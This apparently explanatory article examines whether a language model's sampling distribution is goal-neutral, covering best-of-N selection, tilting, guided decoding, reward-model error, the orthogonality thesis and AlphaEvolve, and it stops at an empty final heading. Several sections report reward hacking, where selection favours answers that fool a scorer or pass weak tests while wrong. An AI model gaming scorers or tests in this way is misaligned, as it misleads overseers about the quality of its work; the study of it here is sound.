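# Whether a language model's sampling distribution is competence without an objective

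## What does it mean for a language model to have competence without an objective?

A large language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It writes answers, letters, proofs and computer code by drawing continuations at random according to those probabilities. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Engineers often have the model write many answers to one request and use a scorer to pick one. The scorer may be a program that checks the answers, a model that predicts what people will like, or another language model. The language model that writes the answers is the generator. Changing the scorer may lead the system to return quite different answers, even though the generator is unchanged.

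The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A generator with a replaceable scorer looks like a small working example, because the competence is in the generator and the goal is in the scorer. Critics object that training has made some answers likely and others rare, so the scorer chooses among proposals that are already biased. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the thesis does not apply to language models at all, because they absorb human values from text along with human knowledge. Much of the dispute is about the generator's probabilities and where they come from.

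### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If u_i is the logit of token i, then

p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work this through for the words "So long and thanks for", with only four candidates for the next word. The logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program draws one word according to these odds, adds it to the text and computes afresh. If it drew "all", the next word is "the" with probability 0.77, so the continuation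 "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Multiplying in this way to the end of the answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt (the text that the user supplies) make up the model's sampling distribution for that prompt.

Users can reshape these odds with a setting, the temperature τ, which divides every logit before softmax does its work. Jurafsky and Martin's four words come out as follows:

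| Next word | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A low temperature concentrates sampling on the most likely word, and a high one spreads it across more words. No temperature changes how the candidate words rank at a given step. Raising the temperature makes rare words more common, but only by gradually discarding what the model has learned about which words fit, until in the limit all words are equally likely.

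The zeros in the table come from rounding. At τ = 0.1 the formula still gives "that" a chance of about four in a hundred million, because an exponential is never exactly zero. Jurafsky and Martin note that plain sampling can produce any token, and that the rare tokens, though individually unlikely, together have enough probability to produce odd sentences fairly often. Two common remedies, top-k and top-p sampling, discard the unlikely tokens at each step, which makes some answers impossible.

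### Where the probabilities come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next at each position. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. It depends only on p and not on any purpose the text might serve, so a recipe is scored in the same way as a sermon or a fraudulent letter.

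A language model is said to have competence without an objective because prediction is the objective of the training process, but it doesn't give the finished program anything to bring about in the world. The same training that teaches a model facts and skills also teaches it the habits of the people who wrote the text. Jurafsky and Martin give some sentences for a model to complete. Predicting the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" takes arithmetic, and completing another sentence takes knowledge of who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. A third begins "The professor said that", and the next word is "he". A model trained on many sentences like the third may learn to associate professors with men.

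A model fresh from pretraining is called a base model. It continues text, which is often different from answering. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a chapter on post-training, reproduce a plainer failure. An early GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, replied with a similar request about the theory of gravity.

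Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, or into a model that reasons at length before it answers. Developers usually combine several methods.

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training with the same penalty, but on a collection of instructions, each paired with a suitable response. The model learns the question-and-answer format and gets better at following instructions, including kinds that aren't in the collection.

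In preference optimisation, annotators see two or more answers to a prompt and mark the one they prefer, which they can do without being able to write a good answer themselves. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, about garlic as a remedy for colds, the preferred answer says that garlic can help but may make you stink, while the rejected one overstates its benefits. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the model directly on these pairs.

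Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same goal but takes more steps. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers shift the language model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers. Lambert credits this method with much of the warmth and polish that users now expect.

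Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check. The language model receives a reward if the final number in a calculation is right, or if its code passes the tests. Much of the ability of models that reason at length comes from this method, though Lambert notes that their developers still use a great deal of RLHF.

How much of the resulting skill is new is open to interpretation. Lambert favours what he calls the elicitation view, that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 in its second version with most of the pretraining unchanged. The increase fits the elicitation view, but it would also fit the view that post-training had taught the model something new.

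### One generator, two scorers

Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Lambert sketches two possible replies. A blunt one tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warm one calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across, and tells the user it is fine to rest.

Suppose a generator writes 16 drafts, some blunt, some warm, and many in between. A firm that sells a brisk productivity tool scores them, rewarding brevity and concrete steps and penalizing talk about feelings, and a blunt draft comes out on top. A counselling service scores the same 16 drafts but rewards acknowledging distress, so a warm draft comes first and the blunt one lands near the bottom. A customer of both would think they had bought two quite different systems.

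A third firm wants the reply to persuade the user to cancel the presentation. If none of the 16 drafts does that, even a perfectly accurate scorer can only pick the one that comes closest.

This example uses best-of-N, which draws N answers from the generator and returns the one the scorer rates highest. Lambert stresses that this leaves the underlying model unmodified. He adds that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query. Guided decoding is a similar method that applies the scorer to partial answers as the generator produces them.

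Developers can also fine-tune the generator on the winning drafts, a method called rejection sampling. The scorer selects drafts as in best-of-N, but after fine-tuning the generator tends to produce the kind of text the scorer rated highly, even without the scorer. The scorer's preference can thus become part of the generator.

### The orthogonality thesis and the argument from construction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle accompany "more or less any final goal". Intelligence here is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and his examples include counting the grains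 of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom allows for exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may be unable to have very complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, observes that many readers misread "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated", which would be a much stronger claim about the systems people are likely to build.

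One way to support a claim about what can exist is to describe how to build it. Take a planner that can predict the outcome of any policy π (a policy is a rule for acting), and take a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number according to how well it meets some goal. The agent then follows the policy

π* = argmax_π E[U(outcome) | π]

that is, the policy with the highest expected utility. U occurs in one place only. Write in a different U and the predicting and searching go on as before, in the service of another goal.

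Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, develops several versions of the argument. His *General Purpose Intelligence* starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that does about as well as any agent could at earning reward, whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, so he moves on to designs that might exist. The design most like a generator with a scorer connects an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions accurately, to an AI of human ability that has some goal G. The lesser AI asks the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then takes the action that best serves G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the thesis has to hold that such an Oracle cannot be built.

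He defends a narrower claim than Bostrom's because he thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for an agent to use, and he argues only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any remaining goal *can exist*. For agents that people could actually build, he says his arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it.

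A language model with a scorer looks like an instance of this arrangement. The generator, whose broad competence came largely from predicting text, takes the place of the Oracle, and the scorer takes the place of the lesser AI with goal G. The scorer can also be replaced while the system is running. The post *Orthogonality is expensive* separates orthogonality in design (for any goal, someone could build a system that pursues it) from orthogonality at runtime (one system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates). Replacing the scorer seems to provide orthogonality at runtime, which is the more demanding of the two.

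Set beside the planner's formula, though, best-of-N has an extra ingredient. For a scorer S and a prompt x, it returns

y* = argmax S(y), over y_1, …, y_N drawn from p(y | x)

The planner searches over all policies, whereas the scorer evaluates only N answers sampled from the generator's distribution, p. Whether this difference undermines the analogy depends on how neutral p is between goals.

### Three ways a generator could be neutral

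"Neutral" can mean at least three things here, and the answer may differ for each.

The weakest reading of competence is **reachability**, which means that for any given objective, answers that serve it have some probability of being sampled. Softmax nearly guarantees this as long as the sampler doesn't cut off unlikely tokens. But reachability isn't enough for competence. A program with no objective that picked each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have perfect reachability, yet it would produce a particular 100-token answer only about once in 10^470 attempts.

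**Equal sample count** is a stronger condition. It requires that equally hard tasks need about the same number of samples, whatever their purpose. If the answers that would satisfy a scorer have a combined probability of p, the generator needs 1/p samples on average to produce one. If one draft in four is warm enough for the counselling service and one in four is blunt enough for the productivity firm, each needs about four drafts. If only one draft in 4,000 urges the user to cancel, the third firm needs a thousand times as many for a reply that is no harder to write. A proof may take more attempts than a limerick for reasons unrelated to purpose, so a fair test needs pairs of tasks that match in difficulty and differ in purpose.

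Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, similarly distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form states that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that pursuing the goal is no harder than the goal itself makes it. Applied to a generator, the strong form would roughly require that it serve all goals equally easily, apart from the difficulty of the goals themselves. The entry also states that particular designs may suit some goals better than others, so a generator that failed this requirement would not by itself refute the general thesis.

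The third sense is **equal quality**, meaning that the model's proposals are as good for one end as for another. Suppose a generator writes speeches for and against a new railway equally often and always takes the side requested, but its speeches in favour are persuasive and its speeches against are weak. A scorer that checks only which side a speech takes would not detect the difference, because both sides need the same number of samples on average. A scorer that measures persuasiveness would select the best of the weak speeches, and more drafts might improve on it only slowly. To detect this kind of bias, a tester has to judge the answers for each end by the standards of that end, which is harder than counting the samples needed to get an answer.

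## How far can choosing among samples move a model's output?

Best-of-N returns one of the answers that the generator has already written, so its reach depends on how often the generator writes answers of the kind the scorer rewards. Suppose those answers have a combined probability of p. One sample misses them with probability 1 − p. The samples are independent, so all N miss with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability

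1 − (1 − p)^N

If the scorer recognises every answer that serves its goal, this is also the chance that best-of-N returns one. It is at most Np, because the chance that at least one of N events occurs can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. When Np is small, the chance is close to Np, so doubling the number of samples roughly doubles it.

The same limit applies to any single answer, whether or not the scorer is accurate. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the generator, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero. Sriraman and Block (2026) rely on this limit in their proofs in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that when an answer is rare but possible, success in practice depends on its probability under the generator and on the number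 of draws.

### Two goals with one generator

Suppose two goals, A and B, are equally hard to serve. For a given prompt, a sampled answer has a probability of 0.2 of serving A and 0.0001 of serving B. Each goal has a scorer that never makes a mistake.

| Samples | Chance of an answer serving A | Chance of an answer serving B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 97% | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% |
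| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

A 95% chance of success takes 14 samples for A and 29,956 for B. At a cent per answer, A costs 14 cents and B costs about 300 dollars. The generator passes the reachability test for both goals but fails the equal-sample-count test, because B needs about 2,000 times as many samples as A. Real values of p vary from problem to problem, and researchers estimate the resulting success rates on benchmarks as pass@k.

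Most scorers give grades instead of a plain yes or no, which calls for a slightly longer formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-N returns a particular answer y, assuming that no two answers get the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y when all N samples score no higher than y but at least one of them is y itself, so

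P(best-of-N returns y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Recall the user who is panicking about a presentation. Suppose half of the generator's drafts are blunt, 30% are in between and 20% are warm. The counselling service ranks warm drafts highest and the productivity firm ranks blunt ones highest. With only four drafts to choose from, the formula gives these odds:

| Kind of draft | Single draft | Best of four, counselling service | Best of four, productivity firm |
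|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 50% | 6% | 94% |
| In between | 30% | 35% | 6% |
| Warm | 20% | 59% | 0.2% |

Reversing the scorer's ranking reverses the kind of draft selected, which is why these systems appear to follow whatever scorer they are given. But with the same number of samples, the productivity firm gets the kind of draft it prefers far more reliably than the counselling service does, because the generator was already more likely to produce that kind.

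### A budget measured in nats

The usual measure of how far selection has moved the output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the generator's probability for answer y and q(y) is the probability after selection, then

D(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

This divergence is the average log of the ratio between an answer's probability after selection and its probability before, taken over the answers the system now returns. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A divergence of zero means selection has not changed the probabilities.

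For best-of-N the divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

The expression is easy to derive when no answer is likely to turn up twice. Each answer has a percentile u between 0 and 1, which is the rank of its score among everything the generator might write. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by N·u^(N−1), which is N at the top and falls toward zero at lower percentiles. The average log of that factor is log N + (N − 1)·E[log u]. For the best of N samples, E[log u] is −1/N, so the average is log N − (N − 1)/N.

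The bound is about 1.8 nats at N = 16 and about 8.2 at N = 10,000. Several earlier papers had treated it as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound and gave an example in which it is far too high. The example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the better one nearly every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound keeps growing. For long texts, where no single wording has much probability, the bound is close to exact as long as N isn't too large.

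The bound limits which goals a given number of samples can reach. Guaranteeing an answer from a set with combined probability p takes a divergence of at least log(1/p), which is 1.6 nats for goal A and 9.2 for goal B. Sixteen samples provide at most 1.8 nats, which is enough for A but far too little for B. Even 10,000 samples provide a little less than B needs. The divergence has no fixed ceiling because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* stresses, the logarithm keeps growing, though slowly. But each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples as the one before.

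Selection looks much more powerful by another common measure, the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the selected answer scores higher than a fresh sample from the generator. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most N/(N + 1), or 94% at N = 16. Each of the 17 samples is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one beats the other 16 only one time in 17. If ties are rare, the win rate is about 94% whatever the scorer rewards. The firm that wants users to cancel their presentations would see its best of 16 drafts win 94% of comparisons on its own graded scale even if none of the drafts suggested cancelling. A high win rate therefore shows that the scorer is selecting among the samples, but not whether any of them was worth selecting.

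### The tilted distribution

Best-of-N is one way of trading score against distance from the generator. The best possible trade has an exact form. Suppose a developer wants the distribution q that maximises

E_q[S(y)] − β·D(q‖p)

where S(y) is the score of answer y and β is the price, in points of score, of each nat of departure from the generator. The solution is

q*(y) = p(y)·exp(S(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y)·exp(S(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute q* into the objective. For any q it equals β·log Z − β·D(q‖q*). The first part doesn't depend on q, and a divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same.

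The tilted distribution multiplies each of the generator's probabilities by a factor that rises exponentially with the score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces this form to work on information theory from the 1960s and 1970s. RLHF and direct preference optimisation aim at the same solution by changing the model's weights. So if post-training has already tilted a generator, tilting it again with a new scorer adds the new reward to the old one in the exponent.

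The formula bears directly on whether a scorer can replace a generator's leanings. Take any two answers, a and b, and compare their log-odds, that is, the log of the ratio of their probabilities:

log(q*(a)/q*(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + (S(a) − S(b))/β

The log-odds after the tilt equal the log-odds before it plus the score difference divided by β. The scorer can outweigh the generator's contribution, but no positive β removes it. In the two-goal example, answers serving A start out 2,000 times as likely as answers serving B, a difference of 7.6 in log-odds. To make the two equally common, a scorer for B's answers must score them 7.6β higher than A's.

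Suppose a scorer adds the same bonus to every answer that serves a given goal and nothing to other answers. A bonus of 4.3β brings A's answers to 95% of the output, but B's to only about 0.75%. Bringing B's to 95% takes 12.2β. A developer can make a fixed bonus equal to that many β by lowering β, but this also magnifies every small error in the scores.

If two answers get the same score, their relative odds don't change. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that when a scorer only passes or fails answers, the tilted distribution becomes the generator's own distribution restricted to the passing answers as β goes to zero. So if a scorer checks only whether a draft urges cancellation, the draft's tone, arguments and honesty still come from the generator, even at unlimited strength. Best-of-N with ties broken at random has the same property. Real scorers check only a few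 properties, so much of what a system with a new scorer returns still comes from the old distribution.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them all changes nothing, while the tilt depends on their size. Even so, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for simplified models of text, that best-of-N with N = exp(mδ) behaves like the optimal tilt as the answer length m grows, where δ is roughly the divergence allowed per token. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer would need about 22,000 samples and a 200-token answer about 485 million. Picking among finished texts therefore takes a very large number of samples to produce small, consistent changes throughout a long text.

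### Guided decoding

Guided decoding avoids much of this cost by steering each answer while the generator is writing it. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, work out a version that leaves the generator's weights untouched. It depends on a value function, V, which gives the expected final score of an unfinished answer if the generator completes it in its usual way. At each step the program chooses the next token z with probability proportional to

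p(z | prompt, text so far)·exp(λ·V(text so far, z))

This is the same tilted distribution, applied one token at a time, with λ in place of 1/β. The program adds λV to the generator's logits before softmax. In the textbook example of "So long and thanks for", if the scorer adds 2 to the logit of "that" and nothing to the others, the probability of "that" rises from 0.08 to 0.39 and that of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.29. The odds of "all" against "your" do not change.

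Tilting by the expected score at each token doesn't exactly reproduce the whole-answer tilt. An exact match would require averaging exp(S/β) over possible endings instead of averaging S. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-level problem is more restrictive than the whole-answer problem.

They also describe a method that lies between the two approaches. The generator writes K versions of the next few tokens, the scorer picks one, and the process repeats from there. Because the selections compound, choosing among four versions at each of ten stages can raise the probability of a given answer by a factor of up to 4^10, or about a million, using roughly the compute needed to write four full answers. Ordinary best-of-N would need about a million samples to have the same limit. The measured gain was smaller. With a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, the method matched the scores of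 ordinary best-of-N using up to ten times fewer samples.

So the N-fold limit on best-of-N doesn't apply to scorers in general. But the gain from guided decoding depends on how well the scorer can predict, from an unfinished answer, whether it will end well if the generator continues as usual. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to answers that serve goal B and 0 to the rest. Before the first word, V is 0.0001. Even an opening that makes B a hundred times more likely has a V of only 0.01, so the scorer's error must be well below 0.01 to detect it. One way to train such a scorer is to let the generator finish many answers and record their scores. Only about ten in 100,000 would serve B, so B's rarity makes it hard to learn which openings lead to B, as well as hard to find B by sampling.

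### What happens when the scorer makes mistakes

The two-goal example assumed a perfect scorer, but a reward model trained on human judgements is only approximately right, and it is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. As N grows, best-of-N draws more unusual answers, and one that the scorer overrates will eventually be selected. The score then keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls, which is called reward hacking or over-optimisation.

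Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the problem a precise form. They compare best-of-N with a target distribution π* that produces good answers, and define the coverage coefficient as

C = E[π*(y)/p(y)], averaged over answers y drawn from π*

The coefficient is large when the generator gives the wanted answers little probability. If the target is the generator restricted to answers that serve a goal, and those answers have combined probability p, then C = 1/p, which is 5 for goal A and 10,000 for goal B.

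They also need the scorer's error, ε, which is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true scores on answers from the generator. An error confined to a set of answers with combined probability p can be as large as ε/√p without raising the average above ε. If true quality runs from 0 to 1 and a very accurate scorer has an ε of 0.01, its error could be at most 0.02 on answers serving A, but could be 1, the full length of the scale, on answers serving B. The scorer could rate every one of B's answers as worthless, or rate worthless answers of similar rarity as perfect, and still look excellent in testing.

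A theorem turns this into a limit on any method that works by sampling and scoring. For a coverage coefficient C of at least 16, Huang and colleagues prove that there are tasks on which every such method falls short of the target's average quality by at least

¼·√(C·ε²)

With ε = 0.01, this is 0.01 when C is 16 and 0.25 when C is 10,000. The theorem covers worst cases, and an actual task may be easier. Still, it shows that a rare goal requires a better scorer as well as more samples.

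For best-of-N itself they prove a guarantee. Once N is large enough relative to C, the shortfall is at most, up to a constant factor,

C·log(1/ε)/N + ε·√N

where the scale again runs from 0 to 1. The part with N in the denominator is the risk of not having drawn a good answer, and it shrinks with more samples. The part with √N is the risk of having drawn an answer that fools the scorer, and it grows. The best N lies in between. Leaving out the constants, with ε = 0.01 the best N for goal A is about 170 and the shortfall about 0.13. For goal B the best N is about 28,000, and the bound comes out above 1, so it guarantees nothing. A companion result shows that the growth with √N isn't just a weakness of the proof, because on some tasks best-of-N really does get worse in this way.

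The researchers then looked for the effect in practice. They had small open models answer each problem in GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics questions, about 20,000 times, and drew subsets of N answers for different values of N. When OASST, a weak reward model, scored the answers, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. The table gives the change in accuracy between a single sample and N = 8,192, for OASST and for ArmoRM, a larger and better reward model.

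| Generator | Best-of-N, OASST | Pessimistic method, OASST | Best-of-N, ArmoRM | Pessimistic method, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak scorer, every generator did worse with more than 8,000 attempts at each problem than with a single attempt. The same number of attempts improved every generator's results with the strong scorer, and Mistral-7B improved the most.

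The pessimistic method in the table is Huang and colleagues' remedy. It replaces the exponential factor of the tilt with a linear one:

q(y) = p(y)·max(0, (S(y) − λ)/β)

The program drops answers that score below a threshold λ and keeps the others with a probability that rises in proportion to their score. It estimates λ from the samples so that the probabilities add up to one. However many samples the program draws, no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely as the generator made it. Extra samples therefore can't push performance below a guaranteed level. If β is well chosen, the shortfall matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. In the experiments, the method prevented the losses with OASST, although the gains for the two Phi models were within the margin of error. With ArmoRM, it did slightly worse than plain best-of-N on three generators and clearly worse on Mistral-7B.

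This protection also makes it harder to give a generator a new goal. It works by keeping the output close to the generator's own distribution, and a cap of 1/β that stops the scorer from promoting rare mistakes also stops it from promoting rare successes. Reaching goal B with any reliability requires a cap of around 10,000.

A later experiment makes the generator's own contribution visible. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, regard the method of Huang and colleagues as too conservative, and penalise individual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the generator's typical answers. Where the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, and they subtract a penalty from its score. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the scorer was again OASST:

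| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both together | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, unlike the arithmetic problems the researchers used to train the penalty. On these tasks, selection by the reward model reduced accuracy almost to zero at N = 512. On both benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the least unusual answer worked better than using it. So for ordinary problems, how typical an answer is of the generator is a better guide to correctness than a weak reward model's score. The same penalty would count against answers that serve goal B, simply because they are unusual.

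### Is best-of-N better than this suggests?

Sriraman and Block think the analysis of Huang and colleagues is too pessimistic about best-of-N. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers and judge systems by win rates, so they may not measure average quality on a numerical scale. A true numerical scale may not even exist if people only ever say which of two answers they prefer. Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten also changes its squared error without changing which answers best-of-N chooses.

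They therefore measure the scorer's error by how often it misjudges a pair of answers from the generator, and they judge the system by its win rate. On these terms, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method that works by sampling and scoring, up to a logarithmic factor. This would explain why this simple method has remained competitive. Best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking, because the part of their bound that comes from scorer errors grows in proportion to N. They propose drawing N answers, keeping the top 1/M of them according to the scorer, and returning one of these at random. Drawing more samples then makes the estimate of the top 1/M more precise without making the selection more extreme.

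Best-of-N looks better under the new measure, but that helps little with rare goals. In the two-goal example, the bound becomes useful for B only when N is well above 10,000, and the scorer must then misjudge far fewer than one pair in 10,000. Only about two pairs in 10,000 contain an answer that serves B, so a scorer could misjudge all of them and still agree with the true preferences 99.98% of the time. Sriraman and Block also prove that, even with a perfect scorer, the number of samples must grow roughly in line with how much more likely the target's answers are under the target than under the generator.

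### Checks that sometimes pass wrong answers

Programs that check answers are often more reliable than reward models. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Tests for code are weaker, since a program can pass them and still be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies systems that keep sampling until an answer passes. Their accuracy can't exceed the share of passing answers that are correct, and more sampling doesn't change that share for a given problem.

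In one study, models available at the time wrote programs for two standard sets of coding tasks, and the programs that passed the usual tests were then run through much more thorough ones. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the usual tests but failed the thorough ones. For some models, this happened so often that no amount of resampling could match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. The problem also got worse with more attempts, because easy tasks were solved early and a passing program was more likely to be wrong on the tasks that remained. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

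Dorner and colleagues derive the limit exactly for best-of-N when answers are either right or wrong. They need only two numbers. One is p, the chance that a single sample is right. The other, s, is how many times likelier a right answer is than a wrong one to receive the very highest scores. (In statistical terms s is the slope of the scorer's ROC curve at the origin.) As N grows without limit, accuracy approaches

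s·p / (s·p + 1 − p)

The final odds of a right answer are s times the generator's starting odds. If both goals in the running example have a good scorer, with s = 100, then with unlimited samples the system serves goal A 96% of the time and goal B 1% of the time. Reaching 95% for B would require an s of about 190,000. The generator's starting odds therefore still affect accuracy even with unlimited samples, unless some right answers score higher than every wrong one. In that case accuracy approaches 100%, as it would with a proof checker.

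It is hard to tell from a small trial which case applies. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a scorer's accuracy levels off below 100%, then for any number of samples N, other scorers could match its accuracy arbitrarily closely up to N and then approach 0% or 100%. This is because early gains depend mainly on how well a scorer rejects obviously bad answers, while the limit depends on how well it judges the few answers it rates highest. When they had Qwen3-1.7B answer a GSM8K question and other models score the answers, the scorers' results were almost identical up to three samples and then diverged.

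## What happens when the scorer is swapped in working systems?

Program search is the best practical evidence that one generator can serve many goals. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini language models to improve computer programs. A user gives it a new goal by writing a new scoring function, without changing the models' weights. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) traces the approach to FunSearch, an earlier system whose programs broke records in combinatorics.

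### How AlphaEvolve works

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user describes the problem in words and supplies a starting program, which can be crude. The user also supplies an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers to maximise. In each round, a controller copies a parent program and a few other earlier programs from a database into a prompt, together with their scores. A language model proposes edits to the parent. The evaluator runs and scores the edited program, and the result goes into the database, where it can supply material for later prompts.

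This loop served very different goals with the same two Gemini models. It produced a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. It also produced a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and a rewrite of a core piece of language-model code that runs 32% faster.

### Sixty-seven problems in mathematics

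*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each problem needed its own evaluator, starting program and prompt, which usually took no more than a few hours to prepare. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most problems, beat it on several and fell short on others.

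In most of these runs the evolving program was itself a search method. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a good mathematical object, and its score was the score of the best object it found. One slow call to a language model could thus set off a cheap search through millions of candidates. Some of the results:

| Problem | What the evaluator rewards | Result | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|
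| Points on a 64 × 64 grid, no three forming an isosceles triangle | Number of points | 112 | 110 |
| Solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes | Volume | At least 1.81 | About 1.77 |
| Ring loading, a problem from network design | Size of an unavoidable imbalance | 1.119 | 1.1 |
| Flat shape that can turn a right-angled corner | Area | Within 0.02% of the optimum | Known optimum |

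The prompt also steered these searches. One problem asked for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite plane that satisfy a condition about lines. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets modestly smaller than the whole plane. The researchers then added to the prompt that a much smaller set was possible, and with the same evaluator, the search soon found sets close to that size. Georgiev and colleagues also report that experts in a problem always got much better results than other users, because they gave better advice in the prompt.

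One problem allows a rough comparison between the goal in the prompt and the goal in the evaluator. The task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one cell bare in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. The search found programs that are optimal for every perfect square. The researchers plotted the results of one of these programs, and it was inconsistent for other values of n. This could be because the evaluator set the goal, or because perfect squares are the easier case.

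### Proposals that exploit the evaluator

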